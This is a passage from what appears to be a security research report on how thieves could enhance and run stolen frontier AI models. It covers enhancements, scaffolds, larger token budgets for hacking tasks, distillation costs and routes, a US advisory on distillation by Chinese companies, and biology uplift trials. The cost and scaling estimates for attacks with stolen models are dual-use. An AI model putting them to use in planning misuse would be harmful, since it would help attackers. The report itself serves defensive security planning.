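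One of their estimates comes from a maths benchmark. A model wrote many answers to each problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the best one. Training the verifier on whether each step was right, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by about 8 points. With the older kind of verifier, the model scored 52 percent, and a larger model with roughly 200 times the training computing scored 72 percent. So 200 times the computing was worth 20 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training computing, the gain from the better verifier is

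200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

The new training for the verifier took about 0.001 percent of the computing used to train the original model. It also took 800,000 human judgements of individual steps, or more than 1,100 hours of work at five seconds each. The survey's cost figures leave out this kind of labour, which a thief would have to pay for.

Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five types. The table gives one example of each.

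| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training computing | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | 0.1% | 1 |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
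| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Choosing between solutions | A verifier that rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote and a program checked | Over 22 on a coding benchmark | 0.04% | 1 |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. These results are the best-known evidence that a finished model is cheap to improve, but they support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to.

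The survey took its numbers from papers by other researchers, who had reasons to choose benchmarks that made their methods look good. The calculation is also very sensitive to how much larger models improve. If the larger model in the maths example had scored 62 percent instead of 72, the same 8 points would have counted as a gain of 69. On one hard maths benchmark, the straight-line method gave a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning and majority voting combined, which Davidson and colleagues treat as a sign that the method had failed. For agents, the comparison often makes no sense, because a model without tools can't browse the web however much training it has had.

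The gains from different enhancements probably don't multiply either. If they did, two enhancements with a gain of 10 each would give a combined gain of 100. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is much lower, but they lacked the data to check. Most enhancements also helped with only a narrow range of tasks. Practice with a calculator helps only with arithmetic, for example, whereas more computing during training helps with almost everything.

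The models were from the GPT-3 and GPT-4 era, and developers have since built several of the enhancements into their products. Current models reason step by step without being prompted, so a thief can't get that gain again. To choose a security level, a developer should measure the score on the dangerous task directly. The compute-equivalent gain is more useful for comparing a thief's work with the developer's own plans. If the developer expects its next model to cross a threshold with ten times the training computing, an enhancement with a gain of 10 on the same task could take a stolen copy of the current model past that threshold.

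### What outside work added to GPT-4

In March 2024, METR compared how much a developer improves a model after the main training run with how much an outside team could then add. It built agents on several versions of GPT-4 and gave them 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple website or answering science questions with a browser.

With METR's most basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5 percent of the tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, succeeded on 30 percent. METR then improved the scaffold in stages, adopting OpenAI's format for calling tools, adding file editing, browsing and vision, and finally having the agent generate eight possible actions at every step. A reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose one.

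All of this raised the success rate from 30 to 38 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. OpenAI's post-training, by contrast, had added about as much as METR's best agent gained from switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Two popular public scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one, so an unskilled thief could easily make the model less capable by accident.

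Someone who steals a finished model also gets the 25 points the developer added, and both rules count those points because they show up in ordinary tests. The rules differ over the last 8 points, which may not be a real gain. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

A thief might do better than METR, which could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, while a thief would have the weights. OpenAI had also probably put more effort into ordinary tasks than into dangerous ones, so the dangerous tasks may have more room for easy gains. But METR had chosen tasks at a difficulty likely to show differences between these agents, which may have inflated all the gains.

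### Better scaffolds now add less on coding tasks

METR's result has held up fairly well for coding. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent, depending on the scaffold, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from real software projects. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 percent, and some of that range is the difference between the two models. High scores leave less room for improvement, but the gain also shrank as a share of failures, since switching from the worst scaffold to the best removed about 30 percent of the older model's failures and at most 16 percent of the newer models'.

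*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks, each in three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variation in success, compared with 2.7 percent for the choice of model and 32 percent for the task. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products, Claude Code and Codex, did no better than METR's own simple scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This is probably because developers now train models extensively to use tools, so the weights already contain much of what a scaffold used to add.

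By contrast, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on a harder coding benchmark in a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's finding, because METR's simple scaffold may have been better than the standard one. A developer that tests with a mediocre scaffold could still underestimate by about 10 points the score a thief would get with a good public one.

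Scaffolds also seem to matter more when the task is open-ended. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares ten models. The stronger ones gained less from a better scaffold on bug repair but more on open-ended work with a whole codebase. In another experiment, on a test for general assistants, changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points, and on the harder questions the most capable model gained the most. Breaking into a company network is closer to open-ended work than to fixing a reported bug, so stronger models' smaller gains on bug repair shouldn't reassure a developer much about hacking.

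### Longer runs now add more on hacking tasks

Running a model for longer used to have limited value. METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, and extra computing at run time added at most four points to gpt-oss's scores in OpenAI's hacking tests. Newer models can keep making progress for far longer.

For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and Irregular tested models released up to November 2025 on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and summarised the earlier work whenever the model's context window filled up. The newest models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, and they gained more from the extra tokens than older models did. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

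Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Suppose a model succeeds at 35 percent of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens and gains 5 points per doubling. It would reach 50 percent after three doublings, at 16 million tokens, without any fine-tuning. A developer that tested only at 2 million tokens would wrongly place this model below a 50 percent threshold, although a thief could reach that threshold just by letting the model run longer.

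AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the same effect by how long tasks take a person. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80 percent chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. The number of tokens a model needs grows almost in proportion to the time a person would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model finished AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

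A thief needs much less skill to give a model more computing at run time than to fine-tune it. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, and the operator needed no particular technical knowledge.

Longer runs help much less when the model can't tell whether it is succeeding. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models up to 999 chances to resubmit an answer. On a test of difficult expert questions, resubmitting added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, but 9 when they didn't. All ten models tested on short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The testers confirmed each success on those tasks, and a real attacker often gets similar confirmation.

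By contrast, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on a benchmark of medical advice. Laboratory troubleshooting may respond differently to a larger budget, but in both tasks the model usually can't check its answer by itself. Fine-tuning may therefore matter much more than extra computing at run time for the model in the running example, whose threshold concerns a laboratory procedure.

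Defenders may not benefit as much as attackers from longer runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on a set of hacking challenges rose with the money and tokens spent. But when agents investigated an attack using a company's records, those that spent more did not reliably do better. Some had missed a key piece of evidence early and used the extra budget on searches that couldn't make up for it.

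### One-off costs and the cost of every attempt

A thief builds a scaffold or fine-tunes a model once, then pays for computing every time the model runs. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) studies attackers who divide a fixed budget between the two. It found that only 8 hours on one H100 chip, or about $16 at $2 an hour, significantly improved results on simple hacking challenges. The gains were larger where a failed attempt leaves no lasting effect on the target. In a real network, a failed attempt can crash a server or alert the defenders, so a thief can't always try again.

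In the March tests, AISI paid about $10 on average for a single attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost first falls as the token budget per attempt grows, because very short attempts rarely succeed, and then rises once the model uses most of the extra tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong.

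If F is the one-off cost, c the cost of an attempt, p the chance that it succeeds and N the number of successes a thief wants, the total is about

F + N × c / p.

If a scaffold costs $20,000 to build and each $10 attempt has a 5 percent chance of working, each success costs an average of $200 beyond the scaffold. A thief who wants one success would spend about $20,200, nearly all of it on the scaffold, while one who wants 10,000 would spend about $2 million, nearly all of it on running the model. A class 3 crime syndicate with $1 million could afford about 4,900 successes.

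A scaffold can make a model cheaper to use without making it succeed much more often, so a developer that looks only at success rates would miss some of its value. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, one of the scaffolds barely changed how often Kimi K3 succeeded but cut the tokens it used per solved task from 2.6 million to 1.3 million. If a $20,000 scaffold halved the cost per success from $200 to $100, it would pay for itself after 200 successes.

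The thief profiles used to set the security level should therefore say how many attempts each attacker wants to make, as well as how much it can spend. Copying one dangerous procedure might take a few successful runs, while attacking thousands of companies takes many more.

### Why a thief may be unable to run the model at scale

The $10 attempts ran on a company's computers, but a thief has to find their own chips. A large model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the chips' memory. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, can stand in for a stolen frontier model. In a common compressed format that uses half a byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 18 of them. In practice, a thief would rent three standard servers with eight chips each, which leaves some memory for the text the model is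 working on.

At $2 per chip, these 24 chips cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. A class 1 amateur with $1,000 could run the model for 21 hours, and a class 2 professional with $10,000 could run it for nearly nine days. A crime syndicate could run it all year for about $420,000. Someone without these chips could keep the weights in slower, cheaper memory, but at five tokens a second the model would take more than two days to write a million tokens.

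Running many attacks at once is much more expensive. If the 24 chips could handle 50 attacks at a time (an invented figure), running 10,000 at once would take 4,800 chips and cost about $230,000 a day. The syndicate would run out of money in less than five days. A state with a large data centre wouldn't have this problem.

The shortage of chips therefore protects well against mass attacks by poorer thieves, but poorly against anything that takes only a few runs. It doesn't justify a lower security level if one careful use of the model could cross the threshold.

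### What a 13-fold yearly fall in price covers

Cheaper computing should weaken this limit, and some measures of the price of AI are falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill is falling 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

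The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it. The rate is about 75-fold a year initially and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) had earlier estimated a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. None of the five benchmarks measures hacking or laboratory work.

The 13-fold yearly fall in cost combines cheaper computing with better models, so a thief holding one stolen model shouldn't expect its running cost to fall that fast. In the science example, a newer model replaced o3-mini. A stolen copy of o3-mini would still need the same calculation for every token.

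Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, separates the two effects using posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026. The price per token of a given model fell by only about 7 percent a year. After adjusting for the rising capability of the models on sale, prices per token fell by about 40 percent a year, entirely because of new models. That decline is much slower than 13-fold, partly because Zhu tracks prices across the whole market instead of the cheapest way to reach a score. Zhu's data on the cost of whole tasks were too limited to test Roodman and Bye's figure.

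The 7 percent probably understates how quickly a thief's costs fall, because a company can keep its prices steady even as the model becomes cheaper to run. The price of chips is a better guide. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016, an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year over nine years. Better software for running models would lower costs further, but nobody has measured by how much for a single fixed model.

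Suppose a campaign with a stolen model costs $1 million to run today. A class 2 attacker with $10,000 could afford it in less than two years if the cost fell 13-fold a year, but only after more than eleven years if it fell 1.5-fold a year. A developer that applied the 13-fold rate to the stolen copy would expect poorer thieves to be able to use it at scale much sooner than they could.

The 13-fold figure is more useful to the developer for judging the alternatives to theft. If a small new model with open weights can do what the stolen one does at a fraction of the cost, a criminal will switch to it. Cheap closed models such as Luna matter less as alternatives, because their developers can filter and monitor their use. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on general benchmarks. An amateur with one such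 card couldn't run a stolen frontier model at a useful speed, but about a year later could probably download an open model with similar general abilities that runs on the card.

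## Allowing for distillation

The small, cheap models that a criminal might use instead of a stolen one are often distilled from larger models. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the major AI companies routinely distil their own best models into lighter versions, such as Google's Gemini Flash series. Academics and other outside researchers also distil commercial models, and most people regard this as legitimate.

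Distillation affects the security of a model's weights in three situations. A thief can improve stolen weights by training them on a stronger model's answers. A thief can also use stolen weights as the teacher to train smaller models that are cheap to run and easy to pass on. Finally, a rival can buy answers through the public service and train its own model on them, without stealing the weights. Better protection of the weights helps in the first two situations but not the third.

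### What each use of a teacher costs

The basic steps of distillation are to collect a large set of questions, have the teacher answer them, throw away the bad answers, and fine-tune the student to make the good ones more likely. Customers see only the teacher's text, and usually not all the reasoning behind it. Someone who holds the weights can record the full reasoning and the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. These probabilities show the student which other words would have been nearly as good, so it learns more from each answer.

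Suppose the student needs 800,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each, or 8 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the answers cost $120,000. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so for a student with 32 billion parameters the total is

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ operations.

An H100 chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 1,070 hours for the training, which would cost about $2,100 at $2 an hour. The same training would cost up to about $190,000 for a stolen model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

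A thief who uses the stolen model as the teacher pays for computing instead of buying answers. If the 24 rented chips from the previous section together produced 2,500 tokens a second (an invented figure), they would generate the 8 billion tokens in 37 days, for about $43,000.

| Situation | Cost of the answers | Cost of the training | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief improves stolen weights with a stronger teacher | $120,000 | Up to $190,000 | Security of the weights |
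| Thief trains a small student on a stolen model's answers | $43,000 | $2,100 | Security of the weights |
| Rival trains its own model on bought answers | $120,000 | Depends on the size of its model | Account checks, monitoring and filters on the service |

These sums exclude the cost of staff and failed attempts, but a class 3 crime syndicate with $1 million could afford any of them. A class 2 attacker with $10,000 could not, though it could download a student model that someone else had made.

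Small student models weaken the protection that a shortage of chips provides. Compressed to 16 gigabytes, a student with 32 billion parameters runs on one good consumer graphics card, whereas the stolen original needs three servers. A thief who wants to attack thousands of companies at once might therefore prefer a student to the more capable original. If the thief publishes the student, the thief's budget no longer limits how many people can misuse it.

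Small models are also easier to smuggle out. A limit of one megabyte per second would delay a two-terabyte file by 23 days but a 16-gigabyte file by less than four and a half hours. An intruder would struggle to train a student inside an enclave that runs only approved code, but the developer may already have distilled one and stored it there. A developer should therefore test its own small versions separately and not rely on a bandwidth cap to protect them. It should not rely on a cap to protect the teacher's recorded answers either, since 8 billion tokens of text fill only about 32 gigabytes.

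### How much ability the student gains

DeepSeek published some of the clearest figures in its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1. It fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that R1 had worked through. The table shows the results for a student with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as R1. The starting scores are for a closely related version of the student and come from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

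| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 26.7% | 72.6% | 79.8% | 86% |
| Broader maths problems (MATH-500) | 84.0% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 77% |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 49.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% | 58% |

The student closed the least of the gap on the science questions, probably because these depend more on knowledge and a smaller model has less room for facts. It can learn a way of reasoning from examples more easily than it can learn all the chemistry missing from its training.

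A few examples can be enough if the student already has the knowledge. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model of the same size on only 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about $14 of computing, and raised the competition maths score from 26.7 to 50 percent. The $14 leaves out most of the work, because the researchers had first chosen the 1,000 questions from a pool of about 59,000.

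Students can also look better than they are. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the students were about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that they had copied its confident style and gained little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The paper concluded that a better base model would help more than additional imitation. DeepSeek's results partly support this, since a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent on the competition maths after training on the same examples as DeepSeek's larger students.

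None of these studies measured a dangerous ability. The closest result comes from OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss, where training on another model's successful hacking solutions added at most four percentage points. A larger set of examples might add more. For now, a developer can't assume that hacking or laboratory skills transfer to a student model as readily as school maths.

### The US agencies' warning about six Chinese companies

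On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory about companies that train their models on answers bought from rivals' models. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They said this involved billions of tokens across millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

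According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the user is, and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When a provider blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. Other software checked the answers for signs that the provider had tampered with them.

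The advisory also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding product into treating itself as a MiniMax product, and that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

Quantities like these are affordable. At $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000, and shared subscriptions could lower the price. The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out data acquired through distillation. Adding $150,000 would raise that figure by less than 3 percent. If the allegation is true, the larger omission is the money DeepSeek would have had to spend to develop the same abilities without a teacher model.

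The agencies' evidence is hard to assess because they list the models and skills each company allegedly targeted, but don't include request logs or matching answers that an outsider could check. Some dates also conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain why the list includes these two models, but not the stated period.

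The Moonshot claim fits the timeline, but only narrowly. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had early access to Fable 5, it had less than seven weeks to collect the answers and train on them. That is enough for a late round of fine-tuning but probably not for the main training run, so most of K3's ability must have come from somewhere else. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when US officials first accused Moonshot in July, researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and some praised K3's technical innovations.

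Like the agencies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have alleged distillation campaigns, and all three published evidence in February 2026, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Open Magazine's *Anthropic Alleges Massive AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms Amid Pentagon Tensions* reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many accounts could have looked like busy customers. It therefore seems likely that large-scale distillation happened, but it is unclear how much it contributed to any particular model.

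China's government rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. It also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* notes that in July the ministry had already flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while calling the practice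 widespread in both countries.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News carried. According to *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026), the foreign ministry had not answered the specific claims by 10 September, and none of the companies was publicly known to have done so.

### When bought answers make theft less useful

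If attackers can get much of a model's ability through its public service, stealing the weights gains them less. The improved-capability rule already accounts for this, because C_open is the best an attacker can do with an open-weight model and a given budget, and the attacker can spend some of that budget on a closed model's answers to use as training data. A tester who fine-tunes the open-weight model only on public data will therefore underestimate C_open.

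In the earlier worked example, a class 4 attacker reached 86 percent with the stolen model and 47 percent with an open-weight one. If training the open-weight model on bought answers closed only a tenth of that gap, it would reach about 51 percent, above the threshold of 50. The required level would then fall from SL4 to SL3. A class 3 attacker reached 74 percent with the stolen model and 36 percent with the open-weight one, so training would have to close about 37 percent of the gap for that attacker to reach the threshold without theft. DeepSeek's student model closed 58 to 86 percent of its gap.

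Lowering the security level because of those maths and science results would be rash. The worked example concerns a dangerous laboratory procedure, and a company's filters are meant to stop customers from buying answers about such procedures. A rival could still buy many answers about ordinary biology, but those may not be enough. Filters are less of an obstacle to learning hacking, because much of the skill comes from general coding, and companies sell coding answers to everyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that distillation adds to the cyber risk from today's models. A developer therefore has more reason to allow for bought answers when setting a hacking threshold than when setting a biological one.

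Stealing a model's weights also gives an attacker more than buying its answers does. The thief has the model's full ability on the day of the theft, which may be months before customers can use it. The thief can also retrain the model freely, query it without being monitored, and read all of its reasoning. A student model trained on bought answers usually starts out behind its teacher. ABC News reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued Chinese companies can "never get ahead" by distilling, which is roughly right for a company that only copies. A company that adds its own reinforcement learning could overtake the teacher on some tasks.

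A company can also reduce the leak through its service after it has begun. The agencies recommend looking for suspicious accounts, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Honest customers whom the company wrongly suspects would also get altered answers. Some routes are harder to close, such as buying other customers' conversations with a model, which *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) calls an elusive problem. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 security researchers found a way to move reasoning records between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

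Lowering the required security level because answers leak would reward careless account checks, since the company could then spend less on protecting its weights. (In 2024 Anthropic withdrew a promise to protect its less capable models against distillation, though it gave a different reason.) The developer should therefore assume competent account checks when it estimates C_open, and lower the level further only once a distilled model is public. It also shouldn't deduct separately for past distillation. If Chinese companies did train on American models, the benefit is already included in their open-weight models' scores and their lag of a few months.

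A developer is well placed to measure how much an attacker could still gain through distillation. It can train the best open-weight model on answers that a paying customer could get with the filters on, keep to the attacker's training budget, and test the result on the dangerous task. Since the developer owns the model being distilled, it pays only for the computing.

### Old weights and new teachers

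The protection an old model needs may not decline every year, because a strong new teacher can supply the successful examples that a weak model rarely produces on its own in reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47 percent on the competition maths, compared with 72.6 percent for the one trained on R1's examples.

Suppose a retired model scores 12 percent on the dangerous task and the threshold is 50 percent. A new model scores 80 percent, and training on its answers closes 58 percent of the gap, the share in DeepSeek's science result. The retired model would then reach

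12 + 0.58 × (80 − 12) ≈ 51 percent.

A thief could now use the old weights to cross the threshold, even though nobody has changed them. A developer that tested the model only at release would miss this.

The same teacher can also train an open-weight student. If the best open-weight model started at 5 percent, it would reach 48.5 percent, which is below the threshold, so an attacker would still need to steal the old model to cross it. If it started at 9 percent or more, it would cross the threshold too, and the attacker would not need to steal anything. The old weights therefore need more protection only while they make a better student than any open-weight model. This period may be short for most models, given how quickly open-weight models catch up.

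The value of the old weights to a thief also depends on the teacher model. If the teacher is an open-weight model that will answer dangerous questions, the thief can use it directly and has little reason to improve the old model. If the teacher is closed, the thief has to get the answers past its filters. The old weights are most valuable when a closed teacher's useful answers look harmless, as in programming, or when the old model contains knowledge that newer models lack. For example, a company might have trained the old model before it began filtering dangerous biology out of its training data. The thief could then use a new teacher to add reasoning skills to the old model's knowledge.

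A developer should therefore retest retired models when a much stronger teacher becomes available, starting with those that are still better than the best open-weight model or that were trained on material the developer now filters out. It can delete weights it no longer needs.

### How stolen training methods stretch a thief's budget

A thief who knows the developer's training methods needs less money for the same improvement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. If a developer's private methods are m months ahead of the public ones, stealing them would multiply what a thief's computing budget can buy by about

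2^(m/8).

A two-year lead in methods would make $1 million of computing as effective as $8 million. In the running example, the fine-tuning that takes the model past the threshold costs $50,000. A class 2 attacker with $10,000 would need to cut that cost fivefold, which would take methods about 19 months ahead of the public ones. The estimated rate of improvement mostly reflects the main training of models, and fine-tuning methods may improve at a different rate. Better methods also wouldn't help a thief who lacks data.

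Stealing the methods is a different task from stealing the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal the methods, and the experts they consulted thought that recruiting or deceiving employees was highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. A thief who takes only the weights may also learn some of the methods, because the weights can reveal them.

A company can protect its methods less strongly than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the methods, which could be reasonable if attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Under the improved-capability rule, that company should test what class 3 and stronger attackers could do with its best methods, since level 2 isn't designed to keep the methods from them. For weaker attackers other than insiders, it could assume they have only public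 methods.

Stolen methods would improve an open-weight model as well, so the developer should use the same methods on both models when it compares them.

In principle, a company could strengthen the protection of its methods instead of its weights, so that a stolen model would remain expensive to improve. This is probably the harder choice at the highest levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting methods at levels 4 and 5 to disrupt research more than protecting weights does, because it means restricting what researchers say, where they travel and which colleagues they can discuss their work with.

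## Judging how much harm the improved model makes possible

After measuring how much fine-tuning, tools or a better teacher would raise a stolen model's test score, a developer still has to judge how much more harm someone could do with the improved model. The running example leaves out this step because its threshold refers directly to guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. In practice, a developer can't put novices in a laboratory every time its model improves, so a figure like 35 or 60 percent usually comes from a written test.

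### Why a higher score may not mean more harm

Many of the written tests in biology have become too easy for models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models mostly scored below experts on public multiple-choice tests in early 2023, but have since passed the experts and come close to the maximum score on most of those tests.

Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, scored 58 percent on a difficult virology test on which experts average 22 percent. Biology experts who worked with it on weapons scenarios were less impressed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, they gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. A 4 would have meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and no expert in Anthropic's tests has yet given any model that rating.

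A model can gain 25 points on a test without making an attack much easier. The test provides the questions, but someone who wants to do harm has to work out what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, obtain materials and do the physical work. Fine-tuning could also make a model more dangerous without changing its score, if the model already scores so close to the maximum that the test can't measure further improvement.

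### How an uplift study works

An uplift study measures what people can do with a model. Researchers give everyone the same task, let some of them use the model, and compare their results with those of a control group that works without it.

The result applies mainly to people like the participants. A model that saves a trained biologist a week may be useless to someone with no lab experience. A study of a hundred novices also provides little evidence about the one person in a thousand who is unusually able and patient, and who may be the main concern.

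The result also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. Anthropic compared its models with the most easily accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. By April 2026 it was measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much less capable. Both comparisons are reasonable for judging whether AI has made the world more dangerous, but they exaggerate what a thief gains by stealing a model. To measure that gain, the control group should have the thief's best alternative, an open-weight model improved on the same budget, but in none of the trials described below did the control group have one.

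To score a trial, researchers can check a physical result, grade a written plan, or ask experts how much the model helped. A physical result is the closest of the three to actual harm, but it is slow and expensive to obtain, so most trials grade plans.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest trial of novices in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the steps of making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions. A random 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which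 group had produced them.

Four people (5.2 percent) in the group with access to the models completed the core set of three tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The trial would probably have missed a moderate effect, though. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 percent in the internet group and 40 percent in the model group, but far fewer people succeeded. The team calculated that with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

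Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the model group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The model group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. When the team pooled all five tasks after the trial, it estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

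The trial is therefore good evidence that these models did not make novices several times more likely to succeed at a typical task, but weak evidence that they gave no help. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone, but it was too small to give a statistically significant result.

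### Trials that grade plans

Anthropic has run planning trials for several generations of its models. For Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group with Claude did notably better, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 protections. In groups this small, one or two unusually able people can shift the average considerably. The Institute's indicator listed no such trial at six other AI companies as of July 2025.

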